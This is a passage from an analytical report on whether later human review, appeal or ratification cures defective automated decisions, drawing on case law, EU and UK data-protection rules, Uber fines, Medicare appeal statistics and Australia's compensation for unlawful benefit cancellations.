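These calculations apply only to the kind of error the auditor planted. A reviewer may notice a letter about a hospital admission but overlook one about a cancelled bus. Planted errors may also be easier to find than the program's own. Ghanem proposes dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the program's own errors by their miss rate on independently planted errors. If a reviewer misses 20% of planted errors but 60% of the program's own, the ratio is 3, and a test using only planted errors would greatly overstate how well the reviewer catches the program's errors.

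The test can also change the behaviour it measures. Reviewers who expect planted errors may read more carefully, which is one reason Ghanem recommends using them regularly. The extra care is good for the agency, but a high score during a test may not reflect how well staff review cases in an ordinary week. Running tests all year at unannounced times, and telling staff about this practice, would reduce the difference.

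The biggest limitation for the fictional audit is that the manager has already signed the 5,000 suspensions. The auditor can plant errors in the manager's next batch, but if the manager now spends two minutes on each file, the auditor will learn little about the earlier review, when the manager spent seven seconds on each.

### Deciding a sample again

The auditor can test a past review with a blind re-decision, in which other people decide some of the same cases without seeing the earlier answers. The auditor draws a random sample from the 5,000 files and removes the program's result and the manager's sign-off. Two experienced officials then decide each case separately, using only what was in the file when the manager signed it. A third settles any disagreement.

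The auditor compares the new answers with what the program and the manager did. Suppose the officials find that 18 of 300 suspensions were wrong, and the manager had approved all 18. The program's error rate in the reviewed files is then about 6%, and the manager caught none of the errors in the sample. The calculation used for planted errors gives an upper limit of about 15% on the manager's catch rate. This is much looser than the 5% limit from 60 planted errors because a random sample contains few mistakes. To find 60 real mistakes at a 6% error rate, the officials would have to decide about 1,000 cases.

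The five suspensions that the manager changed would probably not appear in a sample of 300, so the auditor should add all five separately. If the officials agree with the manager about all of them, the manager may have read at least a few files properly. If the officials would have kept all five suspensions, the changes may have been accidental.

Blind re-decision takes a lot of staff time. If two officials each decide the same 300 files and need ten minutes per file to write a decision with reasons, the work takes 100 hours in total. Like replay, blind re-decision can't supply evidence that was never in the files.

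Officials can also reasonably disagree. Suppose the first two officials reach different results in 8% of cases, mostly over what counts as a reasonable excuse. Another conscientious official might then have approved some of the 18 "wrong" suspensions. The auditor should report how often the officials disagreed and look separately at the suspensions both thought were wrong. If the manager approved those too, the auditor should check whether the file contained a letter that the manager never opened.

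## When a later review repairs a defective decision

Even a careful review can leave a defective decision in place. Suppose the manager at the fictional agency had read all 5,000 files and found every unread explanation, but could only send recommendations to the team that runs the pipeline. If the team ignored them, the suspensions would stand. An auditor therefore has to establish what the reviewer had the power to do. The auditor also has to establish the kind of defect, because a step that supplies missing authority may not make up for a missing hearing.

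### Five kinds of later step

The pipeline suspended one recipient's allowance before anyone read her explanation that her bus had broken down. Five things could happen next:

- In a fresh decision, an official with full powers reads the whole file, asks her for anything that is missing, and decides whether to suspend the allowance as if nobody had decided before.
- In an appeal on the merits, she challenges the suspension and an appeal body decides whether it was right. The rules determine whether that body can hear new evidence and replace the suspension with its own decision.
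- In a review of legality only, a court decides whether the agency followed the law. It can set the suspension aside, but it leaves the agency to decide whether she should lose her allowance.
- In a ratification, an official who had the power to suspend the allowance adopts the pipeline's suspension as their own act.
- In a bare sign-off, a manager approves the suspension without reopening the case.

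Organisations use these names loosely, so the auditor should classify a review by what it involved. An official who reads the affected person's letter, decides that the suspension should continue and signs a form headed "approval" has made a fresh decision. A review by an "appeals officer" who can only check whether the program followed its rules is not an appeal on the merits.

The table gives the usual answers, although the law governing a particular decision can change them. "Sends it back" means the reviewer can set the decision aside but someone else has to decide the case again.

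| Defect | Fresh decision | Appeal on the merits | Review of legality only | Ratification | Bare sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No authority | Repairs it | Repairs it if the appeal body can make the decision itself | Sends it back | Can repair it | No |
| Required consideration missing | Repairs it | Repairs it if the appeal body considers the point afresh | Sends it back | No | No |
| No hearing | Repairs it if the person gets a hearing | Often repairs it, if the hearing is full | Sends it back | No | No |
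| Wrong data | Repairs it if someone corrects the data | Repairs it if the person can bring new evidence | Often cannot correct it | No | No |
| Biased decision-maker | Repairs it if someone impartial decides | Often repairs it, if the appeal body is independent | Sends it back | No | No |

A fresh decision can repair every defect in the table because it replaces the old decision instead of relying on it. It takes effect from its own date, so an official's decision on Friday to continue the suspension does not show that anyone decided properly on Monday.

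One decision can also have several defects. The fictional agency may have lacked the power to let a program decide suspensions, and the program skipped the check for explanations. Ratification might supply the missing authority, but the explanations would still be unread.

### Whether a fair appeal cures an unfair first decision

In *Leary v. National Union of Vehicle Builders*, the English judge Megarry (1970) heard the case of a union member who had fallen behind with his contributions. A branch committee excluded him without his knowledge, so he could not answer the charge, and someone from outside the committee took part in its meeting. The union's appeals council later gave him a full hearing in person. *Leary* nevertheless states, as a general rule, that a fair appeal cannot cure an unfair first hearing. A good argument for this rule is that if an organisation promises someone two chances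 to persuade it and the first is a sham, a person who gets a fair appeal has had only one.

The Privy Council in London, which then heard some Australian appeals, limited the rule in *Calvin v Carr* (1979). The challenger said that an inquiry by the stewards of the Australian Jockey Club had been unfair, but the club's committee had since reheard the whole case on appeal and received new evidence. The Privy Council held that the committee's appeal hearing could cure the unfairness. Lord Wilberforce, who gave its reasons, refused to lay down an absolute rule because organisations and their procedures differ so much.

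He described a range of situations, which the Federal Court of Australia's *Geoffrey Preston v. L. Carmody, J. Cauchi and J. McAuliffe* (1993) sets out at length. If the rules provide for the original body, or an enlarged form of it, to rehear the case, the second hearing normally replaces the first. In other settings, such as some employment or planning disputes, a person may be entitled to a fair hearing at both stages, in which case a fair appeal will not cure an unfair first hearing. In cases between these two, a court has to ask whether the person ended up with a fair result reached by fair methods.

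Lord Wilberforce also explained when an appeal would not cure a defective decision. The original defect might be so flagrant, and its consequences so severe, that even a perfect rehearing could not produce a just result. The appeal might suffer from the same defect as the first hearing, or the appeal body might have a closed mind. It might also be unable to inquire fully, for instance if it had only a transcript of the first hearing.

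Two of these problems are easy to recognise in automated decisions. If the pipeline falsely records that it checked for explanations, and an appeals officer at the agency trusts that record, the appeal repeats the original defect. An officer who sees only the data the program used is in much the same position as an appeal body with only a transcript.

*Calvin* also answers the technical objection that an unfair decision is void, meaning that it has no legal force, and so leaves nothing to appeal against. Lord Wilberforce thought that such a decision is void but may still have some effect until a court or other competent body declares it void. This is a sensible way to treat an automated suspension, because even if the suspension has no legal force, the payment has stopped and the recipient needs somewhere to challenge the decision.

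### Why courts accept an appeal as a cure

In *Twist v Randwick Municipal Council*, a case about a council's power to order the demolition of a building, Justice Mason of the High Court of Australia gave two reasons why an appeal can cure a defective decision. The *Preston* judgment quotes him. First, a person who appeals has chosen to treat the original decision as valid but mistaken, instead of insisting that it be made properly. Second, a court may have to balance the public interest in efficient administration against the individual's interest in a fair hearing, and in appropriate cases a fair hearing on appeal achieves that balance.

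Mason's first reason is weak when someone has lost their income. A recipient whose rent is due may appeal because it is the fastest way to get her allowance back, and she may not know she could challenge the process in court. It would be odd to conclude from this that she accepted an unread explanation as a valid way to decide.

The argument from efficiency is better, but it applies only to people who appeal. If 600 of the agency's 12,000 recipients appeal and get full hearings, the appeals may cure the defect in those 600 cases. The other 11,400 people never get a hearing. Mason also said that the existence of an appeal does not by itself entitle the first decision-maker to deny a hearing. An agency therefore cannot leave the required check out of its pipeline and rely on appeals instead.

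Another argument for cure relies on agreement. *Calvin* suggests that people who join an organisation accept that a decision may start badly if it ends fairly. Members of a racing club may well have accepted its appeal rules, but most people who deal with a benefits agency haven't agreed to its rules in this way. The judge in *Preston* noted that Lord Wilberforce had discussed decisions under contracts and statutes without distinguishing between them, and applied that approach to a decision under a statute. This extends the doctrine to public agencies, but without agreement, the argument has to rest on the quality of the appeal.

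### What a curing appeal looks like

Geoffrey Preston was a psychologist at Australia's Family Court. The court's chief executive retired him for inefficiency in 1992, after taking advice from a committee of three. One member had refused to release a report Preston had written, and he argued that her involvement created an appearance of bias.

Preston had already appealed to a separate committee, which spent six days on the case, heard witnesses and accepted new evidence. It confirmed his retirement, mainly because of his attitude to supervision. But it also found insufficient evidence for two of the chief executive's other reasons, and thought that some of Preston's criticisms of the court could have been useful. An auditor should value that kind of disagreement because it shows that the committee reached its result by its own reasoning and did not just adopt the chief executive's.

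Justice Wilcox held that the appeal would have cured any bias. He didn't need this point to decide the case, because he thought that an adviser could have prior opinions without making the chief executive's decision unfair. He also thought that Preston had waited too long to object. Still, he identified two conditions for cure from earlier cases:

- The review must be a full hearing at which the person may present additional evidence.
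- The reviewer must have the power to substitute their own decision for the original one.

In two earlier cases about employees of Australia's telecommunications commission, the review failed the second condition. The tribunal could only make a recommendation to the commission, which had made the original decision. Wilcox pointed out in one of those cases that the commission might then reject the recommendation for reasons affected by the original defect. The manager who can only send recommendations to the pipeline team has the same problem.

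How much power a reviewer needs to repair a defective decision is less clear. Preston's appeal committee could confirm his retirement or cancel it, but could not choose a milder measure. In another case about this kind of committee, Justice Neaves had concluded that the appeal was not "full and comprehensive", partly because of that limit. Wilcox thought the limit favoured the employee, because a committee that found retirement too harsh had to cancel it, and the employee then escaped any penalty.

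That reasoning works only if reviewers are willing to cancel a decision. Suppose the agency's rules allow a reduced allowance as well as a suspension, but the review screen offers only "keep suspension" and "restore in full". A reviewer who thinks a recipient deserves a small reduction may keep an excessive suspension rather than restore the whole amount. An auditor should compare the options on the screen with the outcomes the rules allow.

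A narrow review also fails to repair a defective decision. According to the summary of *Calvin v Carr*, a tribunal in the British employment case *Whitbread and Co plc v Mills* held that an appeal limited to reviewing an earlier disciplinary hearing could not remedy that hearing's defects. The appeal would have had to rehear the case. If an organisation wants a later review to make up for a missing hearing, it has to let people say what they would have said before the original decision.

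German social law also lets an authority repair its failure to hold a hearing by validly hearing the person later. The law's strict rule on omitted hearings does not apply in that case.

### What ratification can supply

Ratification, a doctrine of agency law, lets a person adopt something that another did in their name without permission, so it is the natural way to repair a decision made without authority. Take the insurer whose schedule lets only the claims manager refuse claims, up to €20,000 each. If a program has refused 400 claims within that limit, the manager may be able to adopt the refusals, because she could have made them herself. She cannot adopt the refusal of a €30,000 claim, because it exceeds her own authority.

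Under the general law of agency, someone who ratifies an act also has to know the important facts about it. Which facts the manager needs to know depends on what the program did. If it refused every claim for an accident that happened after the policy expired, she can check the rule and the dates and then adopt all 400 refusals in one document. If it predicted which claims were fraudulent, the important facts differ from one claimant to the next, and she has to open the files. Once she has weighed the evidence in each file, she has made 400 new decisions and doesn't need to ratify the program's.

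The agency's manager fails this condition. If the manager relied on the pipeline's mark, they believed the check had taken place when it had not. Telling the manager about the error beforehand would help only a little, because they would still not know whether any particular recipient had sent an explanation.

Deadlines may also prevent ratification. Suppose the insurer's policy requires it to refuse a claim within 30 days or pay. If the manager could adopt an unauthorised refusal on day 90, the deadline would give claimants little protection. An auditor of a late ratification should therefore check whether the manager could still have refused the claim on the day she ratified the refusal.

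Ratification could not have validated the 985 unlawful cancellations in Australia, because nobody had considered whether cancellation was appropriate. If the department's Secretary had signed a list of all 985, the Secretary would have adopted them without anyone having considered that question.

The online shop's engineer is a closer case. If the company's rules let her approve releases, her Monday signature might ratify the release of the new deletion program. But she would have to know what she was approving. If she saw only the title "speed up nightly deletion", she did not know that the program also deleted the data of inactive customers. A company that wants such signatures to count as ratification should say in its rules what the engineer must read and whether she can approve a release after it has happened.

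### Reasons written afterwards

Reviewers often write the reasons for a decision after it has taken effect. If they record reasons that someone had at the time, this can help a court understand the decision. Supplying new reasons is harder to justify.

An official who refused an application on Monday can explain on Thursday what she was thinking, and the auditor can compare her account with her notes. When a program made the decision, nobody was thinking about the case at the time, so the honest explanation is a description of the rule or model and the data it used. A manager who adds that the recipient "had no convincing excuse" is describing a judgement that nobody made.

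Suppose the pipeline suspends a recipient for missing an appointment on 3 March. A reviewer discovers that she attended it but missed another on 10 March, and changes the reason on the file. The absence on 10 March might justify a new suspension, once someone has asked her to explain it, but it cannot be the reason for a suspension that began on 4 March. If the agency edits the file without telling her, she will also prepare her appeal against an accusation it has dropped.

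English courts have been cautious about late evidence. In *Hippolyte*, the Court of Appeal refused to admit the Home Secretary's late witness statement. In *Bradbury*, later environmental assessments persuaded the court only that their absence had made no difference. The original decision had still been made without them.

A later body can uphold a decision for different reasons if it has the power to decide the case itself. Preston's appeal committee relied on a narrower set of reasons than the chief executive had, but it heard Preston on them first. Reviewers relying on a new reason should likewise let the person respond to it before they record a new decision with its true date.

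### The argument for curing a defect by sign-off

The fictional agency might defend the manager's 5,000 approvals as follows:

1. The manager had the power to suspend these allowances.
2. The manager reviewed the suspensions and reached the same result as the pipeline.
3. A proper decision at the start would have had the same result.
4. Deciding the cases again would therefore change nothing, and the defect is cured.

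The first premise may be true, because the manager's delegation may cover suspensions and the software may let the manager lift them. But as the Australian cancellations showed, a person can have a power without using it. If the manager approved whatever was on the screen, the power to lift suspensions did not affect the outcome.

The second premise treats a reviewer's agreement with the program as if it were a conclusion about the case. A reviewer who clicks "approve" on every file will agree with the program whether it is right or wrong, so their agreement is not evidence about any of the cases.

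This can be put in numbers. As before, let e be the share of the pipeline's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer changes, and f the share of right decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Among the decisions that the reviewer approves, the share that are wrong is:

e(1−c) / (e(1−c) + (1−e)(1−f))

The numerator covers the wrong decisions the reviewer missed, and the denominator adds the right decisions the reviewer approved. Suppose 6% of the 5,000 suspensions, or 300, were wrong. A careful reviewer with c = 80% and f = 1% would approve 60 wrong suspensions and 4,653 right ones. Only about 1.3% of the approved suspensions would be wrong, so approval would be a reason to trust them.

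If a reviewer approves everything, c and f are both zero and the formula gives 6%, the same share as before the review. The manager who changed five suspensions did hardly better. Even if all five were wrong, 295 of the remaining 4,995 were wrong too, or 5.9%. The approvals therefore gave the agency almost no new reason to believe that any of the approved suspensions was right.

The third premise is about materiality, and an auditor can test it without the manager. If complete records show that a recipient never sent an explanation, the skipped check did not change her suspension, whether or not the manager saw her file. If she did send one, the auditor can't tell from the manager's signature how an official who read it would have responded.

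A rubber-stamp review therefore does not support the argument that the defect made no difference. The agency needs other evidence for that, and if the evidence is good, the agency can rely on it without the review. The argument also does not cover defects that matter whatever the outcome, such as a biased decision-maker.

If the manager had read each file, considered each explanation, and been willing to restore the payments, the second premise would be true and the argument much stronger. But the manager would then have made 5,000 fresh decisions, and those would repair the defect. An agency in that position should present them as such, with reasons, instead of claiming that a signature validated the pipeline's work.

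### The defence of late approval

There is still a serious case for letting organisations approve past decisions without reopening each one, especially when the decisions were favourable. Suppose the agency discovers that a program without proper authority approved 3,000 allowances, and the recipients have spent the money on rent. Treating every approval as invalid would punish people who did nothing wrong. If an authorised official can adopt the approvals together, the recipients can stop worrying about repayment. Such a doctrine might also have helped Mr Pintarich, who borrowed money because of a letter that nobody at the tax office had read.

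Finality also has value when decisions go against people. Officials, courts and the people affected all need disputes to end, and an agency that had to reopen files after every minor procedural mistake would have less time for new applicants. Finality is a weaker defence when the agency has not told people about the mistake, because they have had no real chance to object.

The second consideration is officials' time. If they need ten minutes to decide each case and give reasons, all 12,000 suspensions would take 2,000 hours. They would spend most of that time confirming suspensions, since about 94% would have gone out even with a working check. A manager could sign the list in ten hours, and most recipients would end up in the same position.

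But the agency could instead run the corrected checker on all 12,000 cases, which should find about 720 recipients who sent explanations. Deciding those cases properly would take around 120 hours. For the rest, the agency can keep a record that no explanation existed, which is better evidence than a signature. The workload therefore justifies sorting the cases before reviewing them, but not approving them unread.

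Sorting does not work for every defect. When the law requires an official to exercise discretion in each case, as it did in Australia after 2022, a program can't identify the cases in which an official would have been lenient. The agency may then have to decide every case again. If that is too expensive, it could restore all the payments, which costs money but spares people the consequences of its mistake.

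Late approval is easiest to defend in software. Suppose an agent corrects a spelling mistake on a help page and a bot releases the change without the required approval. The page is now right, and the company would gain nothing by restoring the mistake, approving the correction and releasing it again. An engineer can review the change in a few seconds, approve it and record that the approval came late. The engineer can still withdraw the change, and nobody has lost a hearing. *Calvin* similarly warned against making private organisations' disputes too much like court cases. This defence doesn't cover the deletion program, because someone approving the deletion on Monday has no real choice about data that has already gone.

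### When human intervention is a safeguard

Later human review has different roles in EU and UK data protection law. The EU's GDPR generally bans solely automated decisions with significant effects, but Article 22(2) allows them when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that provides suitable protection, or based on the person's explicit consent.

Article 22(3) requires safeguards for decisions that rely on the contract or consent exception, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. When the organisation relies on a law instead, that law must provide the protection. Article 22(3) makes human intervention a condition of decisions that an exception already permits and does not create a fourth exception.

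The National Law Review describes the intervention required under these exceptions as "meaningful" and warns that a nominal review, or routine approval of a system's recommendation, is unlikely to be enough. Such a review therefore probably doesn't satisfy the safeguard for decisions the exceptions permit, and it cannot make a forbidden decision permissible.

The UK has largely reversed this starting point and now generally allows such decisions. Article 22C, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added to the UK GDPR, requires safeguards that:

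- give the person information about the decision;
- let them make representations about it;
- let them obtain human intervention;
- let them contest it.

Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. The organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a combination of other conditions, including a substantial public interest. The fictional agency's broken pipeline suspended people without using their letters. If a repaired version read the letters and decided each case itself, it might use details of hospital admissions, and the agency would then have to meet these conditions.

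Article 22C leaves some doubt about how good the later review has to be. The Act uses "meaningful human involvement" to define which decisions are automated, but Article 22C refers only to "human intervention", so an organisation might argue that a lighter review is enough. That argument is hard to reconcile with the separate right to contest the decision, which would be of little use if the reviewer could not change it. Ministers can settle part of this through regulations on how and when organisations must provide the safeguards, and on which measures do not satisfy them.

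The Act's law enforcement rules come closest to accepting later review as a substitute for the usual safeguards. Under section 50C, an authority can omit those safeguards for specified reasons, such as to avoid prejudicing a criminal investigation. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Whoever assesses that involvement must consider how far the authority relied on profiling when it reconsidered the decision. Reconsideration replaces only the safeguards, so the authority still needs permission to make the decision, and the separate limits on using sensitive data still apply.

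### One suspension under both laws

A fictional delivery company uses the same software in France and the UK. At 2 a.m. on Monday, the software suspends a courier's account because a long detour looks like fraud. It uses no sensitive data in making the decision. The courier can't earn anything through the company during the suspension. He asks for a review, and on Thursday an employee with full power to change the decision reads the file, listens to his explanation that a road was closed, and restores the account.

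In France, the auditor first asks whether an exception applied on Monday. The courier did not consent, and no law authorised the suspension. The company may argue that the suspension was necessary for its contract with him, but it would have to explain why an employee could assess the evidence on Thursday and not before the suspension. If that argument fails, no exception applied on Monday and the suspension was unlawful from the start, even though Thursday's review was good and restored his account.

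In the UK, the company doesn't need one of those exceptions, so the auditor checks whether it had the four safeguards in place. If the courier was properly informed and could easily request the review, Thursday's decision is part of how the company complied. If he had to keep emailing until an employee improvised a review, the outcome was the same, but the evidence of compliance is much weaker because the Act requires the safeguards to be in place.

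| Facts | EU GDPR | UK GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| No exception; full review on Thursday | Monday's suspension was unlawful | Can be lawful if the safeguards were in place |
| Contract exception applies; full review on Thursday | Can be lawful | Can be lawful if the safeguards were in place |
| Contract exception applies; employee approves the suspension unread | The safeguard probably failed | The safeguard probably failed |
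| No exception; employee approves the suspension unread | Unlawful on Monday, and the sign-off adds nothing | The safeguard probably failed |

A quick review can keep a temporary measure from becoming a significant decision. If the program had suspended the account at 2 a.m. and an employee had restored it ten minutes later, before the courier noticed, the suspension might not have affected him significantly, in which case Article 22 would not have applied. The auditor still has to check what the person lost in the meantime.

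Both laws rely heavily on people asking for a review. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), a survey by the Dutch data protection authority found that almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a person to intervene in an automated decision. People also need to know what to dispute. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that, under the ICO's draft guidance, organisations should explain the particular decision and the aspects of the person's case that influenced it, not just repeat a general privacy notice. If the courier learns only that he "breached our terms", he can't know that he should mention the closed road.

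The agency manager's 5,000 sign-offs would not meet the UK safeguards either, because they gave recipients no information and no opportunity to make representations. Voluntary reviews may find mistakes that nobody has complained about, but they don't replace a process that the people affected can start themselves.

### What the rulings decide

No published ruling appears to decide directly whether a later human review can make a forbidden automated decision lawful. The Dutch data protection authority's fine against Uber comes closest. According to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*, the authority considered that the prohibition covered both temporary and permanent deactivations. An Uber spokesperson said that the company's policies included human reviews and opportunities for drivers to dispute suspensions, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Dutch regulator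 fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions*.

The authority's finding suggests that the possibility of a later review did not exempt the suspensions from the prohibition. Treating this as a ruling on whether later review cures a defective decision would go too far. The published summaries don't report whether Uber claimed that a particular review had repaired a particular suspension, or how the authority would have responded. Uber's description of its policies also doesn't establish what reviews it offered drivers between 2018 and 2022.

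Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that, in an earlier Dutch ruling, the court rejected Uber's reliance on a "human in the loop" because it found that the reviews were only a symbolic act. The ruling supports the view that a rubber stamp does not count as human involvement, but it leaves open what a thorough later review could achieve.

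In Uber's appeal against the fine, a court could decide whether later review cures a prohibited automated decision. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* confirms that there is no final judicial decision yet. A court could uphold the fine just by finding that no person was involved before the accounts closed. It would have to rule on cure only if Uber showed that people with full powers had promptly reconsidered the suspensions, and argued that this made them lawful. Until a court accepts such an argument, an organisation in the EU would be unwise to let a program make a prohibited decision in the hope that a later review will make it lawful.

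## What a later review leaves unrepaired

The fictional courier whose account an employee restored on Thursday got about as good a review as anyone could expect, but he still earned nothing through the company from Monday to Thursday. His review also didn't help other couriers who were wrongly suspended by the software and never asked for a review. If the company had taken two years to look at his case, he might have been unable to prove that a specific road was closed that night.

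### Losses before the review

Back pay replaces missing income but not the other losses its absence causes. Suppose the fictional agency suspends an allowance on 1 March, and an official restores it on 12 April with six weeks of back pay. By then the recipient has paid a late fee on her rent and borrowed money at interest. An auditor who closes the case when the back pay arrives will miss the late fee and the interest.

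Sometimes a reviewer cannot order the payment of arrears. DEWR's *Compensation for Detriment caused by Defective Administration under section 42AF(2)(d)* contains the Australian department's instructions for reviewing the 985 unlawful cancellations. Limits on arrears left no practical remedy under social security law, so the department used a separate scheme that compensates people when the law does not require payment. An auditor should therefore check how far back a favourable decision can restore payments.

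In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered when the government must hold a hearing before it takes a benefit away. It weighed three things:

- how much the person stands to lose;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials concluded that he was no longer disabled. He could respond in writing before the payments stopped and have a full hearing afterwards, and he would receive the missed payments if he won. The court held that this was enough. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) had required a hearing before the government stopped welfare payments, but the court distinguished that case because people on welfare depend on the money to live.

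The fictional agency's recipients got less process than Eldridge did, because nobody read what they had written. Some of them may have no other income. Officials would have needed only around 120 hours to decide the roughly 720 cases in which the recipient had sent an explanation. The *Mathews* factors therefore strongly favour reading the explanations before payments stop. They give much less support to an oral hearing in all 12,000 cases, since most recipients had sent no explanation.

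Even a short delay before an automated decision takes effect can help. In the penalty stage of Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, the computer system suspended payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report recommended that, before a suspension, the agencies ideally give people five days to get back in touch or provide a valid reason. On 26 October 2026, DEWR restarted suspensions for refusing suitable work and gave people five business days to get back in touch or provide a valid reason first.

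### People the review never reaches

A good review corrects few mistakes if few of the people affected get one. Let v be the share of wronged people whose cases someone reviews, and c, as before, the reviewer's catch rate. Then:

share of wrong decisions corrected = v × c

Suppose 10% of the 720 wronged recipients at the fictional agency get a review, and the reviewers correct 80% of those decisions. They would correct 8% of the wrong suspensions, or about 58, and leave about 662 people with a wrong suspension. Because the 720 is estimated from a sample, the number corrected could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 89.

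Perfect reviewers would raise the number of corrected cases from 58 to only 72. If the agency kept its current reviewers but had them review half of the wronged recipients' cases, it would correct 288. The share of errors they catch might fall a little as they review more cases, because people with strong evidence may be the most likely to ask for a review.

People can also fail to get a review because they don't know where to ask. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the Australian agencies' information for job seekers "vague and incoherent". Services Australia did not review disputed demerits, the marks that count towards a penalty. It sent job seekers back to DEWR or to the employment provider that had given them the demerit.

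### What appeal statistics can show

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's Medicare insurance, which mainly covers older people. Patients often need prior authorization, meaning the insurer's approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by a US health policy research organisation, gives the following figures for that year:

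| | Figure for 2024 |
|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million |
| Requests the insurer denied, fully or partly | 4.1 million (7.7%) |
| Denials that someone appealed | 11.5% |
| Appeals that fully or partly reversed the denial | 80.7% |

Multiplying the last two rates shows that appeals reversed about 9.3% of all denials, or roughly 380,000. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 80.7% of all denials were wrong. Let a be the share of denials that someone appealed, r the share of appeals that succeeded, and u the unknown share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake and every failed one did not, the error rate among all denials is:

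e = a·r + (1−a)·u

The appeal statistics are compatible with an error rate among all denials of anywhere from 9.3%, if every unappealed denial was right, to 97.8%, if every unappealed denial was wrong.

Patients and doctors choose which denials to appeal, and they may choose the ones that are easiest to overturn. Others may give up a good case because the patient is too ill to pursue it. A reversal also doesn't prove that the insurer misjudged the information it had, since KFF notes that the first request may have lacked documents.

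The share of denials appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, while more than 80% of appeals continued to succeed. The success rate didn't fall as more people appealed, as it might have if only the strongest cases had been appealed in 2019. This hints that many unappealed denials would also have been overturned on review, but the treatments and the insurers' rules may have changed too.

The reversal rate also depends heavily on what people are appealing. In traditional Medicare in 2022, people appealed only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals. They appealed 19.6% of denials for certain ambulance journeys and won 26.3%. Among Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, the share of appeals that succeeded ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. An auditor can't rank these insurers' first decisions from those rates, because Centene's reviewers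 may be more willing to change a decision.

At the fictional agency, an estimate based on appeals could be far too high. Suppose 90 recipients appeal, 72 of whom had their allowances wrongly suspended, and reviewers restore the allowances of 58 of those 72. The reversal rate is 58 of 90 appeals, or 64%, which would suggest about 7,700 wrong suspensions if it applied to all 12,000. The random sample put the number at about 720. An auditor who has only appeal statistics should draw a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed and have officials decide them again.

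### When the evidence has gone

A recipient whose bus broke down can probably prove it the same week with a message from the bus company or a call to another passenger. Two years later, the company may have deleted its records, and she may not remember the date.

The agency's file may never have contained the important facts. Services Australia assesses whether people in the Targeted Compliance Framework are capable of meeting their requirements. In the third quarter of 2024, 61% of its findings that someone was not capable rested on "newly disclosed information", according to DEWR statistics that the Commonwealth Ombudsman cites. By the time of a later review, the person may no longer have proof of such information.

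When evidence has disappeared, the result often depends on who had to provide it. A recipient loses if she must show that her bus broke down, but wins if the agency must show that she had no good excuse. Requiring the agency to provide the evidence means that people who had no excuse will sometimes be paid, but it makes the organisation that made the mistake bear the consequences of the delay.

An organisation that discovers a defect should stop deleting the relevant records at once, even if it doesn't yet know how it will put things right. It should also tell people promptly which decision is in doubt and when it took effect, so that they can keep their own evidence.

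### Compensation for the Australian cancellations

DEWR reviewed all 985 cancellations, which affected 964 people, so its review initially avoided the usual coverage problems. Reviewing officers could accept that the process had been defective without examining that question in each case. They had to decide whether it was "probable" that the person's payment would have continued if an official had properly exercised the discretion to cancel.

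The instructions told officers to consider housing, illness, domestic violence, caring duties and paid work, among other things. Officers could use facts that had emerged since the cancellation. If the first officer didn't recommend compensation, a colleague checked the case before the department asked the person for more information. People who qualified received four weeks of income support at their previous rate.

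DEWR argued that its compensation scheme required it to assess each person's actual loss. It said the aim was to put people in the position they would have been in without the error. On that view, the error had caused no loss to someone whose payment an official would have lawfully cancelled.

The department recommended compensation for 603 people based on its own records. It invited the other 361 to send more information. Only 54 did, and 37 of them then qualified. The department found another 11 eligible people by searching its records again, which brought the total to 651 people and A$936,124.80. By 1 December 2025, it had paid A$872,963.80 to 604 of them.

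Of the people who replied, 69% qualified. Nobody knows how many of the 307 who did not reply would have qualified. Even at half that rate, about 105 of them would have been eligible, possibly including some of the 11 people the department found on its own.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that this approach was not fair or reasonable. Some people might also have lost their payments under a lawful process, but the agencies had still cancelled them unlawfully, with immediate consequences. In some cases more than three years had passed, and the department was asking people for old information to correct its own error.

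The Ombudsman also criticised how the department communicated with people. Its first letter did not say when or why the cancellation had happened. A later letter said they would receive compensation but not how much. Anyone with further losses, such as a penalty for a missed bill, had to make a second claim, and by 1 December nobody had made one. It is hard to believe that none of the 964 people had further losses after each had gone four weeks without income support.

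Many of the people affected were already in a difficult position. First Nations people made up 46% of them, but averaged 16% of people using the employment service over much of the same period. Records showed at least one recognised vulnerability, such as homelessness or mental illness, for 24% of those affected.

The Ombudsman recommended that the department explain the original decision clearly, consider economic and non-economic losses, and help people describe those losses before it decided on compensation. He did not recommend paying all 964 people automatically. The department accepted the recommendations that concerned it, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

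The department had a reasonable case for looking at individual losses. Compensation is public money, and a person who would have lost four weeks' support anyway is not in the same position as one who would have kept it. But because no official had exercised the discretion, the department could only guess what one would have decided. Under its test, people who could not show that an official would probably have decided differently lost out because of doubt that the agencies had created.

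The department's instructions also described the test inconsistently. In one paragraph the test is whether an official "may" have made a different decision, in others whether this was "probable", and in another whether new information "could" have changed the result. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* gives the public another version, in which people received compensation if the original decision had overlooked relevant information in the records. In a close case, the result might depend on which sentence the officer followed.

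Paying everyone would have been fairly cheap. At the average recommended payment of about A$1,440, paying the remaining 313 people would have cost around A$450,000. The department could have weighed that sum against the cost of its officers' reviews and the likelihood that it was refusing people whose evidence had disappeared.

### What changed in 2026

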